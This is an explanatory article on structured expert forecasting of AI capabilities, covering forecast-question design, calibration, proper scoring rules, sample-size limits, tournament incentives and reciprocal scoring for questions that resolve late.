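# Structured Expert Forecasting of AI Capabilities and Pre-registered Disagreement

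## Forecasts of AI capabilities and the people who make them

Structured forecasting of AI capabilities means asking people how likely it is that AI systems will be able to do a particular thing by a particular date, and recording the answers as probabilities that can be checked against later events. Researchers gather these probabilities through surveys, standing panels and tournaments, and sometimes from two opponents who want to settle an argument. Such forecasts are needed because informed people disagree widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) notes that people with much the same training, employer and data still come to very different views about how soon AI will match human beings at most work. Language models drafted the report, which was published by the American research organisation RAND, and human researchers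 checked and revised it.

Structured forecasting methods predate their use on AI. In the 1950s researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers, and answer again. In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a rule for scoring weather forecasters on their probabilities. IARPA, the research arm of the American intelligence agencies, used Brier's rule in four geopolitical forecasting tournaments that it sponsored between 2011 and 2015, in which five university teams competed. The Good Judgment Project won each year. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019), written by the project's leaders, describes over a million forecasts by thousands of volunteers on more than 500 events. AI forecasters have since adopted many of the project's methods, and some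 of its people have worked on AI forecasting.

### From a claim to a forecast question

Arguments about AI capabilities start with claims such as "AI will soon do research mathematics", which are too vague to be shown wrong. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) point out that "might happen" can mean anything from 10% to 90% depending on context, and that forecasters who seem to be wrong can always reply that the event almost happened or will still happen. Vague wording also misleads people who are not arguing. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, the American joint chiefs of staff put the chance of success at roughly 30% but told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance". According to Mellers and colleagues, he took this to mean better odds than the chiefs intended.

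A forecast question is a question about the future with a date and written criteria that decide its answer. Applying those resolution criteria to what actually happened is called resolving the question. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, put a question about mathematics to the expert panel of the Forecasting Research Institute, a research organisation that specialises in this work. It concerned FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems in several tiers of difficulty. With a yes-or-no threshold added, their question comes out roughly like this:

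> Will any AI model score at least 90% on Tiers 1 to 3 of FrontierMath by 1 January 2028? The answer will be based on scores reported by Epoch AI, the benchmark's developer, and confirmed by the institute's staff. If Epoch AI changes the problems, other than by adding a fourth tier, the institute will pay to test the leading models on the April 2025 version. If that is impossible, or if nobody has reported a score during the preceding year, the institute will decide after consulting at least three specialists from outside the panel. If a model scored substantially higher because it learned the problems in training, the institute may adjust or discard the score.

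The panelists themselves gave numbers rather than a yes or no. For the start of 2026, 2028 and 2031, each gave the scores they thought the best model had a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of staying below. The two forms express the same belief. For example, someone whose 75% figure for 2028 is a score of 90 sees a 25% chance of a higher score.

Most of the wording deals with things that could go wrong, and even wording this careful sometimes fails. Murphy and colleagues had to drop a question about AI in school lessons because forecasters had read it in opposite ways. Precise wording also narrows the question. Here it replaces "research mathematics" with an exam that has known answers, and a model could score 90% on it without ever having posed a problem worth solving. The result therefore doesn't fully settle the claim that prompted the question, and someone who considers FrontierMath a poor proxy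 for research can accept the result without changing their mind.

### Calibration and discrimination

Once questions have resolved, a forecaster's probabilities can be judged separately on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often events happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 20% chance, about 20% of them happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. To see the difference, suppose three hypothetical forecasters gave the following answers to ten questions, of which five resolved yes and five resolved no.

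| Forecaster | Probabilities for the five events that happened | Probabilities for the five that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% |
| Ben | 80%, 80%, 80%, 80%, 20% | 80%, 20%, 20%, 20%, 20% |
| Chloe | 30%, 30%, 30%, 30%, 30% | 10%, 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% |

Ana's calibration is perfect, since half of her 50% events happened, but her forecasts are useless for distinguishing events that happened from those that did not. Chloe's discrimination is perfect, since she gave every event that happened a higher probability than every event that did not, but her calibration is terrible because all of her 30% events happened. Ben is calibrated (four of his five 80% events happened, and one of his five 20% events) and discriminates fairly well. The Brier score is the squared difference between a probability and the outcome, so lower is better. It averages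 0.16 for Ben and 0.25 for both Ana and Chloe, which shows that forecasters with opposite faults can get the same score.

Ten forecasts are far too few to judge a real forecaster. A well-calibrated forecaster who assigns 80% to each of five events will see exactly four of them happen only about 41% of the time. Many works on forecasting, including *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), use "resolution" to mean discrimination, which is unrelated to resolving a question.

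### Experts, superforecasters and the public

A domain expert is a person with professional knowledge of a question's subject, regardless of their forecasting record. For AI, the term covers more than computer scientists. Murphy and colleagues' 339 experts include economists, policy researchers and employees of AI companies, because the team wanted people policymakers would be likely to consult. Knowing a subject does not guarantee accurate probability estimates. In a study of political judgment published in 2005, Tetlock gathered about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts and found that the experts were overconfident and struggled to outperform simple statistical models. Tetlock and colleagues later warned against reading too much into this result, since the experts had been promised anonymity and had no contest to win.

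Superforecasters are generalists selected for accuracy alone. At the end of each tournament year, the Good Judgment Project placed the top 2% of its volunteers in elite teams for the following year. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that 83% of the volunteers were men, 74% were American citizens, and their average age was forty. Later, the operator of Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, also began adding the site's most accurate forecasters to the list of superforecasters.

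Superforecasters were the top 2% of participants in a forecasting tournament. If they had succeeded by luck, their accuracy should have fallen back towards the average in the next season. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that it did not, two years in a row. This is good evidence of lasting skill, though the superforecasters were also given a flattering title and strong teammates, and Tetlock and colleagues wondered how ordinary forecasters would have done with the same encouragement. It also does not show that superforecasters are a distinct kind of person. The forum post *Are “superforecasters” a real phenomenon?* quotes a book reviewer's complaint that the 2% cutoff was only the researchers' choice, and that nobody has shown a gap in ability there.

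Superforecasters earned that title mostly by forecasting geopolitics, so it is unclear whether their skill carries over to AI. Sarma and colleagues see no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give forecasting skill relative to knowledge of AI in forecasts of human-level AI. The limited evidence on nearer-term questions favours neither group. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions about AI and other risks.

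Members of the public take part mainly as a baseline for testing whether expertise changes the forecasts. The 1,400 people in Murphy and colleagues' sample may not be typical of the public, because they were largely veterans of earlier studies who had shown unusual diligence. The researchers weighted their answers to resemble the US population. AI systems have recently joined as forecasters too. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters from Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots, but the difference was not statistically significant.

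### What the questions measure

Many forecast questions about AI capabilities use a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems with known answers. MATH consists of problems from high-school mathematics competitions. MMLU, released in 2020, tests expert-level knowledge with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. FrontierMath contains hundreds of original, unpublished problems that typically take an expert mathematician hours or days, and a guess has a less than 1% chance of being right. The time horizon, a measure from the research organisation METR, is a duration instead of a percentage. It is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate, such as 50%.

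### Why AI is hard to forecast

The Good Judgment Project trained its volunteers to start with reference classes, meaning groups of similar past cases, before considering the details of a case. Election forecasters can use earlier elections, but forecasters of human-level AI have no comparable record because no forecast of it has ever resolved yes. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 old predictions about AI in which the experts' dates looked no different from those of laypeople or from predictions that had already failed. Most historical predictions of this sort were informal and had vague targets, so the finding is stronger evidence against informal prediction than against forecasting with resolution criteria. Forecasters can use earlier benchmarks as a reference class for questions about new ones, but there are not many of them.

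Benchmarks also become less useful over time. GPT-3 scored about 43% on MMLU in 2020, compared with around 90% for human experts. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, and many leading models then scored in the high 80s, so the test could hardly distinguish between them, a problem known as saturation. Scores can also rise for reasons unrelated to ability. In one experiment that Sarma and colleagues describe, GPT-4 could supply a missing answer option from MMLU 57% of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the questions in training. Developers replace or correct outdated tests, so a forecaster looking five years ahead has to predict what will happen to the test as well as how the models will progress. This is why the FrontierMath question needs its long list of provisions.

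Progress can also be steady on one scale and look sudden on another. The logit of a score *p* is the natural logarithm of the odds of a right answer, *p*/(1 − *p*). If successive models start at about 2% and gain exactly one logit a year, their yearly scores will be 2%, 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. A forecaster who has seen the first three scores and adds another seven points will expect 19%, but the next score is 27%. Near the top, the same method gives a forecast that is too high. Adding another 23 points to 73% gives 96%, but the next score is 88%.

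Long problems produce a similar effect. If a problem takes fifty correct steps, a model that gets 90% of steps right solves about 0.5% of such problems, and one that gets 99% right solves about 60%. Sarma and colleagues cite Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), who found that apparent jumps in ability became smooth curves when they scored the models' log-probabilities instead of counting right and wrong answers.

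Even on the right scale, a forecast can be far off if the slope is wrong. METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025, which is a straight line on a log scale. At that rate, a one-hour horizon would grow to about 11 hours in two years. If it doubled every four months, it would grow to 64 hours.

The people involved also have interests that can affect their forecasts. Employees of AI companies may know about models that nobody outside has seen, but their employers profit when investors expect fast progress. Prominent sceptics have reputations to protect. AI companies can also fund the benchmarks used to test their models. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The contributing mathematicians learned this only on the day the company announced its o3 model's results.

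Organisers of a panel can correct for differences between the experts they invite and those who respond. Of the experts Murphy and colleagues invited, 18% worked at leading AI laboratories, compared with only 8% of those who responded. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common, made up 14% of those invited and 28% of respondents. Weighting the answers to match the make-up of the invited experts left the main results unchanged. This is reassuring about the sample, but weighting cannot correct a bias that most people in a group share.

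### Pre-registered disagreement

In a pre-registered disagreement, each side records its probability for the same checkable outcome before the evidence arrives. The nearest idea in the older literature is the "reputational bet" of Tetlock and colleagues, who wanted rival camps in psychology to agree in advance on which results would make them more or less confident. For example, before the IARPA data came in, critics and defenders of the concept of general intelligence could have committed to predictions about whether scores on an abstract-reasoning test would predict forecasting accuracy. The proposal drew on adversarial collaboration, in which opponents design and carry out a study together.

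If someone forecasts a 70% chance of an event and it happens, an onlooker learns little, because people with quite different views of the world might have made the same forecast. An onlooker learns more from two opposed forecasts. Suppose an optimist gives 70% to the FrontierMath question above and a sceptic gives 20%. A yes favours the optimist by 70 to 20, or 3.5 to 1, and a no favours the sceptic by 80 to 30, or about 2.7 to 1. An onlooker who began undecided and assumes that one of the two has the right probability should end up about 78% confident in the optimist after a yes, or 73% confident in the sceptic after a no. If the forecasts had been 60% and 55%, a yes would have moved the onlooker from 50% to 52%.

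A question is therefore more useful the further apart the two sides' probabilities are, and the main task is finding one on which they differ. Forecasters call such a question a crux if it resolves early and its answer would change a person's view on the main issue. Both sides also agree on the wording beforehand, which makes it harder for the loser to claim afterwards that the test was unfair. In 2014, Tetlock and colleagues suspected that people who compete on these terms learn to make more cautious claims, but they had not shown this.

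Cruxes about AI can be surprisingly scarce. Sarma and colleagues examine the dispute over whether more computing power will be enough to carry present methods to human-level AI. They observe that both camps expect benchmark scores to keep rising, so the two sides would nearly agree on a bet about next year's scores. They disagree about whether models will cope with tasks unlike anything in their training, and Sarma and colleagues think nobody yet knows how to build a test that reliably distinguishes that ability from clever pattern-matching.

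## How forecasts are scored once the outcome is known

A scoring rule turns a probability and an outcome into a number. To see how the common rules work, suppose that the best score on some benchmark is equally likely to rise by any amount from 0 to 20 points over the next year. Two forecasters estimate the chance that it will rise by more than 18 points. The true chance is 10%, but forecaster A says 5% and forecaster B says 20%. In practice nobody knows the true chance, but assuming one lets us work out each forecaster's expected score.

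### The Brier score and the log score

The Brier score is (*q* − *y*)², where *q* is the forecast and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A's score is therefore 0.9025 if the event happens and 0.0025 if it doesn't. If the event has a 10% chance of happening, A's expected score is 0.1 × 0.9025 + 0.9 × 0.0025 = 0.0925, and B's is 0.100. A forecast of 10% has an expected score of 0.090, which is better than either.

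No other forecast can beat 10% here. If the true chance is *p*, the expected Brier score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The forecaster can't affect the first term, and the second is zero only when *q* equals *p*. A forecaster who doesn't know *p* can substitute their own belief for it and will still find that honesty gives the best expected score. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call a rule proper if no other report has a better expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one.

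Many reasonable-looking rules are not proper. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a guide for users of the public forecasting site, gives the example of a rule that scores forecasters by the probability they gave to whatever happened, with higher scores being better. Under this rule, a forecaster who believes an event has a 10% chance has an expected score of 0.82 for reporting 10%, 0.86 for reporting A's 5%, and 0.90 for reporting 0%. Forecasters would therefore do best by giving 0% to every event they think is unlikely.

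The log score is −ln of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so lower is again better. (Metaculus leaves out the minus sign, so higher is better there.) Its expected value is −*p* ln *q* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*). The slope with respect to *q* is (*q* − *p*)/(*q*(1 − *q*)), which is negative when *q* is below *p* and positive when it is above. The expected score is therefore lowest at *q* = *p*, so the log score is also proper.

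| Forecast | Brier score if yes | Brier score if no | Expected Brier score | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 | 0.0925 | 0.346 |
| Honest: 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.090 | 0.325 |
| B: 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.100 | 0.362 |

(Some publications add up the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every Brier score, so A's 0.0925 becomes 0.185.)

The two rules differ most on confident mistakes. A Brier score cannot exceed 1, but the log score is infinite for a forecaster who gave 0% to an event that happened. Metaculus points out that moving from 99% to 99.9% improves the log score by 0.009 if the forecaster is right but worsens it by 2.3 if they are wrong. The site accepts only forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes-or-no questions.

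The choice of rule can also change which of two mistaken forecasters scores better. If A had said 2% instead of 5%, A's expected Brier score would be 0.096, still better than B's, but A's expected log score would be 0.409, much worse than B's. Waghmare and Ziegel note that such differences in ranking persist however much data there is, and that no choice of rule avoids them. An organiser who worries most about forecasters giving very low probabilities to events that then happen has a reason to prefer the log score.

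### How many questions it takes

A's forecasts are better than B's on the Brier score, but it takes hundreds of questions to show it. Suppose they answer many independent questions like this one, A always with 5% and B always with 20%. A gains 0.0375 on B each time the event doesn't happen and loses 0.2625 each time it does. The average gap is 0.0075 per question in A's favour, with a standard deviation of 0.09. After *n* questions the standard error of the average gap is 0.09/√*n*, so the expected gap doesn't reach two standard errors until *n* is 576.

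The number is so large because the true rate of 10% is close to 12.5%, the midpoint between the two forecasts, and A leads only while fewer than 12.5% of the events have happened. After 20 questions, three events are enough to put B ahead, and the chance of three or more is 32%. Even with 576 questions, there is only a 50% chance that the measured gap will exceed two standard errors. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 1,130 questions. With the log score, even a 50% chance takes about 3,400, because the log score penalizes A for halving the true rate and B for doubling it more equally.

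Large errors show up much sooner. Someone who answered 50% every time should fall two standard errors behind A after about 12 questions. A short record can therefore be enough to identify a very inaccurate forecaster, but not to rank several who are all fairly accurate.

*Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, a simulation by a Metaculus employee, reaches similar conclusions with more varied questions. It compares a perfect forecaster, who always reports the true probability, with others whose forecasts contain random noise. On 50 questions, the noisiest forecaster beat the perfect one about 8% of the time, and one with half as much noise did so about 24% of the time. Even with 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill, the difference in scores was statistically significant less than half the time. A commenter objected that gaps among the top twenty forecasters in a real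 Metaculus cup were as large as the simulated gap between the perfect forecaster and the noisiest one. However, contest scores reflect luck as well as skill, so the gaps between them overstate the differences in skill.

These calculations assume that the questions are independent, but questions about AI rarely are. If one company releases an unusually strong model, questions about ten different benchmarks may all resolve yes in the same month. Suppose the outcomes have a correlation of 0.1, so that when one of the 10% events happens, the chance of any other rises to 19%. Forty such questions then provide as much information about the gap between A and B as roughly eight independent ones. Adding more questions helps little, because at this correlation even an unlimited number would provide only as much information as ten independent ones.

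This matters for the finding in the previous section that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate on 38 questions. If those questions had been independent and similar to the one here, the standard error would have been about 0.015, twice the gap between A and B. The result is good evidence against a huge difference between the groups, but little evidence for or against a modest one.

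People who follow a tournament also tend to check the leaderboard as questions resolve and announce a winner when the lead looks convincing. The two-standard-error test isn't valid here, because a lead that fluctuates by chance will eventually exceed two standard errors. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2024) replaces the usual confidence interval with a sequence of intervals that remains valid whenever the observer decides to stop.

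### Numerical forecasts

Many questions about AI ask for a number instead of a yes or no. Quantile loss is a way to score answers such as the 25%, 50% and 75% figures that the Forecasting Research Institute's panelists gave for FrontierMath. If a forecaster names *q* as the value that the outcome has a probability *τ* of staying below, and the outcome is *y*, the loss is

*τ*(*y* − *q*) if *y* is above *q*, and (1 − *τ*)(*q* − *y*) if *y* is below it

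At the 90% level, the loss is 0.9 for each point by which the forecast is too low and 0.1 for each point by which it is too high. Raising the forecast slightly therefore reduces the loss by 0.9 per point if the outcome is higher and increases it by 0.1 per point if the outcome is lower. These effects balance on average when the outcome has a 90% chance of being lower, so forecasters minimize their expected loss by reporting the value they actually believe is the 90th percentile.

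In the benchmark example, the correct 90% figure is a rise of 18 points. Suppose A gives 17 and B gives 20. The expected losses are 0.925 for A, 1.00 for B and 0.90 for someone who says 18.

If a forecaster states a whole probability distribution, organisers can use the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − 1{*y* ≤ *x*})² d*x*

Here *F*(*x*) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most *x*, and 1{*y* ≤ *x*} is 1 if the outcome was at most *x* and 0 otherwise. For any single threshold *x*, the squared term is the Brier score for the question "Will the outcome be at most *x*?", and the table above gives its expected values for a threshold of 18 points. The integral adds up these Brier scores over every threshold. Forecasters minimise each expected score by reporting their honest probabilities, so they also minimise the expected total. The CRPS is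 also twice the average quantile loss over all levels from 0 to 1, so scoring three quantiles approximates it roughly.

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, point out that the CRPS has the same unit as the outcome and becomes the absolute error when the forecast is a single number. It also gives credit for near misses. The log score for numerical questions depends only on the probability density at the exact outcome, so a forecaster gets no credit for putting high probability one point away. The statistician José Bernardo defended this, arguing that only the probability near the true value should count, while atmospheric scientists have preferred rules that take distance into account. Those rules seem better for benchmark scores, because a forecast that is one point off is nearly as useful as a perfect one.

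Scores are of little use, however, for judging forecasts of extreme outcomes. Waghmare and Ziegel cite a proof that a forecast can have an expected score as close as you like to the best possible one and still be wrong about the far tail of the distribution. A forecaster's good record on ordinary benchmark questions is therefore weak evidence that their probabilities for very fast progress are accurate.

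### Calibration, discrimination and base uncertainty

An average Brier score can be split into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + base uncertainty

Calculating miscalibration and discrimination starts with grouping forecasts that gave the same probability and finding how often the events in each group happened. Miscalibration is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the frequency in its group. Discrimination is the average squared difference between the frequency in each group and the overall frequency, *f*. Base uncertainty is *f*(1 − *f*), which is the same for everyone who answered the same questions.

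Half of the questions that Ana, Ben and Chloe answered in the previous section resolved yes, so the base uncertainty was 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Base uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Chloe | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Chloe's forecasts are far more valuable than Ana's, despite the equal scores, because anyone who noticed Chloe's pattern could replace her 30% with 100% and her 10% with 0% and get a perfect score. No such replacement would improve Ana's forecasts. A and B have no discrimination, since each gives the same answer to every question. In the long run, miscalibration adds 0.0025 to A's score and 0.01 to B's, on top of a base uncertainty of 0.09.

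The split can mislead when there are few questions. On 20 independent events that each have a 10% chance, a perfectly calibrated forecaster should expect a measured miscalibration of 0.0045, more than A's real miscalibration.

### Baselines and other forecasters

Raw scores are hard to compare across sets of questions because some sets are inherently more uncertain than others. Always saying 10% about events that happen 10% of the time gives a Brier score of 0.09, while always saying 50% about events that happen half the time gives 0.25, though neither forecaster distinguishes the events that happen from those that don't. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only if the forecasters faced exactly the same situations. Meteorologists address this with a skill score, which for the Brier score is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's average score to that of a reference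 forecast. A perfect forecaster gets 1, and one who only matches the reference gets 0.

The result depends heavily on the reference forecast. A's expected scores give a skill of 0.63 against a constant forecast of 50%, but −0.03 against a constant forecast of 10%, the true base rate.

For numerical questions about AI, the usual reference forecasts are no change and a continuation of the trend. In the benchmark example, the no-change forecast has an expected error of 10 points. If earlier scores rose by 10 points a year, the trend forecast has an expected error of 5. Someone who states the true distribution has an expected CRPS of 3.3, which gives a skill of 0.67 against no change but only 0.33 against the trend. Because AI benchmark scores mostly go up, beating the no-change forecast is weak evidence of forecasting ability. Organisers also need to fix the trend's starting date and its scale,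 such as percentages or logits, before the outcome is known.

Dividing by the reference score generally makes a proper rule improper. Suppose there is one question and the reference forecast is 10%. The reference's Brier score is 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't, so dividing makes the same error count 81 times as much if the event doesn't happen. A forecaster who believes 20% would get the best expected skill score by reporting 0.3%. According to Gneiting and Raftery, this incentive fades as the number of independent questions grows. Subtracting the reference score instead avoids the problem, because the forecaster can't affect the amount subtracted.

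Metaculus's baseline score subtracts the logarithmic score of a 50% forecast from the forecaster's own. For a yes-or-no question it equals 100 × (1 + log₂ *q*), where *q* is the probability given to what happened, so a forecast of 50% scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100. A's expected score is 50, B's is 48 and the honest forecaster's is 53. All three are well above 0 because 50% is a poor forecast for an unlikely event.

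The site's peer score is 100 times the difference between a forecaster's log score and the average log score of everyone else on the question, with the sign chosen so that higher is better. If A and B were the only participants, A would get +17 and B −17 if the event didn't happen, and A would get −139 and B +139 if it did. Peer scores on a question always sum to zero. A surprising outcome worsens most participants' log scores, so comparing them removes much of the effect of a hard question. But a peer score also depends on who else took part, so a middling score against strong forecasters may reflect more skill than a high score against weak ones.

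### Forecasts that change over time

Most platforms let people update their forecasts, and a forecast made the day before a question resolves is usually easier than one made a year earlier. Metaculus therefore averages scores over the whole time a question is open. Its guide describes a five-day question that resolves yes. A forecaster starts on the second day with a baseline score of −32, improves to +49 on the third day, makes no change on the fourth and reaches +68 on the fifth. The first day, when they had no forecast, counts as zero, so their average is +27.

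Averaging a forecaster's scores over the time a question is open can make a proper scoring rule improper if the question might resolve early. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, found this flaw in the rule used by Good Judgment Open and related sites. In their example, a question has a 10% chance of resolving yes after two weeks and otherwise resolves no after a year. The first two weeks make up the forecaster's whole score if the question resolves yes, but only 2/52 of it if the question resolves no. A forecaster who believes 10% therefore gets the best expected score by reporting 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52), or 74%, for the first two weeks.

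The remedy is to divide the total score by the question's planned length, even if it resolves early. Metaculus does this by counting the score as zero from the early resolution to the scheduled closing date. The correction matters for AI questions because many ask "Will a model do this by a certain date?", and these can resolve early only if the answer is yes.

The flaw also affected the IARPA tournaments. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it had reported the problem to IARPA at the time, but the other participants had voted against correcting it. In Sempere and Lawsen's two scenarios, exaggerated forecasts gained up to about 20%. They conclude that the Good Judgment Project would have won anyway, because its superforecasters' median forecast was 35% to 72% more accurate than any other team's.

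### Questions of unequal difficulty

Forecasters usually choose which questions to answer, and an average Brier score rewards them for choosing easy ones. Sempere and Lawsen show that to protect an average of 0.09, a forecaster should skip every question whose probability lies between 10% and 90%, even if they know that probability exactly. Any forecast between 30% and 70% would worsen their average whatever the outcome.

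Scoring people relative to the crowd and adding up the results removes the reason to skip hard questions but creates a reason to copy the crowd. If A and B are the crowd, their average forecast is 12.5%, which has an expected Brier score of 0.0906. The average of their individual expected scores is 0.0963, so someone who knows nothing about the subject can beat that average by 0.0057 per question by repeating the crowd's forecast. To discourage this, Metaculus hides the crowd's forecast at the start of many tournament questions.

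Organisers can avoid both problems by making everyone answer every question, or by filling each gap with the crowd's median. Analysts can also estimate each question's difficulty and each forecaster's skill together, with statistical models like those used for school tests. These models only work if some forecasters answered questions from both sets, since otherwise a good score could be due to either skill or easy questions.

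Current comparisons between people and AI systems have this problem. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch says that the superforecasters' forecasts on the ForecastBench leaderboard are two years old and that today's models answer completely different questions. Hatch heads Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, so he has an interest in the outcome. His objection is still a good reason not to compare raw scores, though adjusting for question difficulty could partly address it.

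### Why prizes for first place reward exaggeration

A proper scoring rule encourages honesty only if forecasters want the best expected score, but in most tournaments they want to win. Suppose A and B compete on a single question, each trusts their own estimate, and the better Brier score takes the prize. B thinks the event has a 20% chance. If B says 20%, B wins only if the event happens. If B says 4%, just below A's forecast, B wins whenever the event doesn't happen, which B thinks has an 80% chance. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) make this argument in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, using forecasters who believe 80% and 90%.

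Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 competition to forecast American college basketball games, modeled both the games and his rivals' likely entries. He then used the two models to search for the entry with the best chance of a top-five finish.

Sempere and Lawsen used simulations to estimate how much forecasters gain by exaggerating. They put a perfect forecaster in a tournament with 30 other players and five numerical questions, scored by Metaculus's rule. When it reported honestly, the perfect forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time, not much better than the 9.7% expected from luck alone. Distorting one answer raised this to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%, though the difference between 16.2% and 17.3% may be chance. The incentive to distort a single answer was much weaker in tournaments with more than about ten questions. Correlated questions are equivalent to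 a smaller number of independent ones, so a tournament with many questions about AI may still reward distortion.

Competition also discourages people from sharing what they know. Metaculus's Forecasting AI Progress tournament had $50,000 in prizes, and its organisers eventually required at least three comments from each participant. One of the site's top ten forecasters told Sempere and Lawsen that they had commented less over time after realising it was better for them not to share.

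Witkowski and colleagues prove that no competition with a single prize can make honesty strictly the best policy if the forecasts and outcomes alone determine the winner. Their solution is a lottery. With *n* forecasters on one question, each person's chance of winning is

(1/*n*) × (1 + own score − average score of the others)

where the score is 1 minus the Brier score. The forecaster's report affects only their own score, and their chance of winning rises in step with it, so honesty is the best policy again. But the lottery often rewards the wrong person. A's chance of beating B would be only 50.4%. Witkowski and colleagues show that with two forecasters and one question, under mild conditions, no other honest method picks the better forecaster more often.

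One proposal for longer tournaments is to hold a separate lottery for each question and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster becomes almost certain to win as the number of questions grows, but the number needed can be enormous. After 576 questions, A would lead B on total Brier score about 97% of the time, whereas the lotteries would need roughly 70,000 questions to be as reliable. The lotteries also guarantee honest forecasts only if learning the answer to one question wouldn't change anyone's forecast on another, which is seldom true of questions about AI.

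Since March 2024, Metaculus has divided its tournament prizes in proportion to the square of each forecaster's total peer score. Forecasters with a negative total receive nothing, and questions that are highly correlated with others get less weight. Metaculus describes the method as effectively proper for the top quarter of forecasters, provided there are enough independent questions.

Forecasters compete for the title of superforecaster as well as for money, and a high rank can help a career even if a lottery decides who gets paid. Sempere and Lawsen suggest keeping winners anonymous, perhaps with larger payments to make up for the lost prestige. They also suggest paying groups for their joint accuracy, which would give members a reason to share information.

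## How forecasts are scored when the outcome cannot be observed in time

The scoring rules in the previous section all compare a forecast with an outcome. Someone who gives a 40% chance that human-level AI will exist by 2050 may have to wait more than twenty years for a score. Until then, nobody can tell whether this person is good at such forecasts, and a prize payable in 2050 gives them little reason to spend a week on research now. Even in 2050, people could agree about everything AI systems can do and still disagree about whether any of them is an artificial general intelligence (AGI), because the term has no agreed test.

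Some researchers look for cruxes that resolve sooner. Others use intersubjective questions, which are scored against the answers of other forecasters or a later panel instead of an observed event. Organisers can score questions about current opinions within days, but they still have to wait for a later panel's verdict.

### Reciprocal scoring

In the preprint *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose paying forecasters to predict each other's forecasts. An organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records and divides them into two teams that cannot communicate. Everyone answers the same questions, and each person's prize depends on how close their forecast is to the other team's median. If the other team is skilled and trying to be accurate, a forecaster's best guess at that median is also their best guess at the true answer.

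Scoring forecasters against each other's answers only works if they expect each other to make an effort. In the paper's example, three people estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century. Each can say 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a prize only if all three answers match. Three lazy answers of 0 are as stable as three careful answers of 500 million, because nobody gains by changing their answer alone.

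Two further assumptions rule out the lazy solutions. Everyone must know that at least one of the three always does the serious work, and must believe that serious work leads to the same answer. The second is doubtful for AI, where experts disagree widely.

Forecasters also have a reason to ignore information that the other team lacks, such as an article in a language few people read. Karger and colleagues argue that a large team is unlikely to miss such information. If each of 50 opponents has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. But one person can hardly move the median of 50, so whoever finds the article also has to convince their teammates. Friends on opposite teams could also cheat by agreeing on their answers. Organisers can make this harder by keeping membership secret or adding more teams.

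### Two tests of reciprocal scoring

The first study tested the method on questions that did resolve. In early June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including COVID-19 cases in India, the price of oil and the temperature in New York. For each quantity, they estimated the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. One group competed for $100 prizes on accuracy, another competed on how close their forecasts were to those of a panel of superforecasters, and a control group could win the same prizes by lottery. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions.

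The table gives each group's median error on a scale where the control group's mean is 0 and lower is better.

| Group | People | Error of the 50% figure | Error of all five figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Paid for matching superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Paid for accuracy | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

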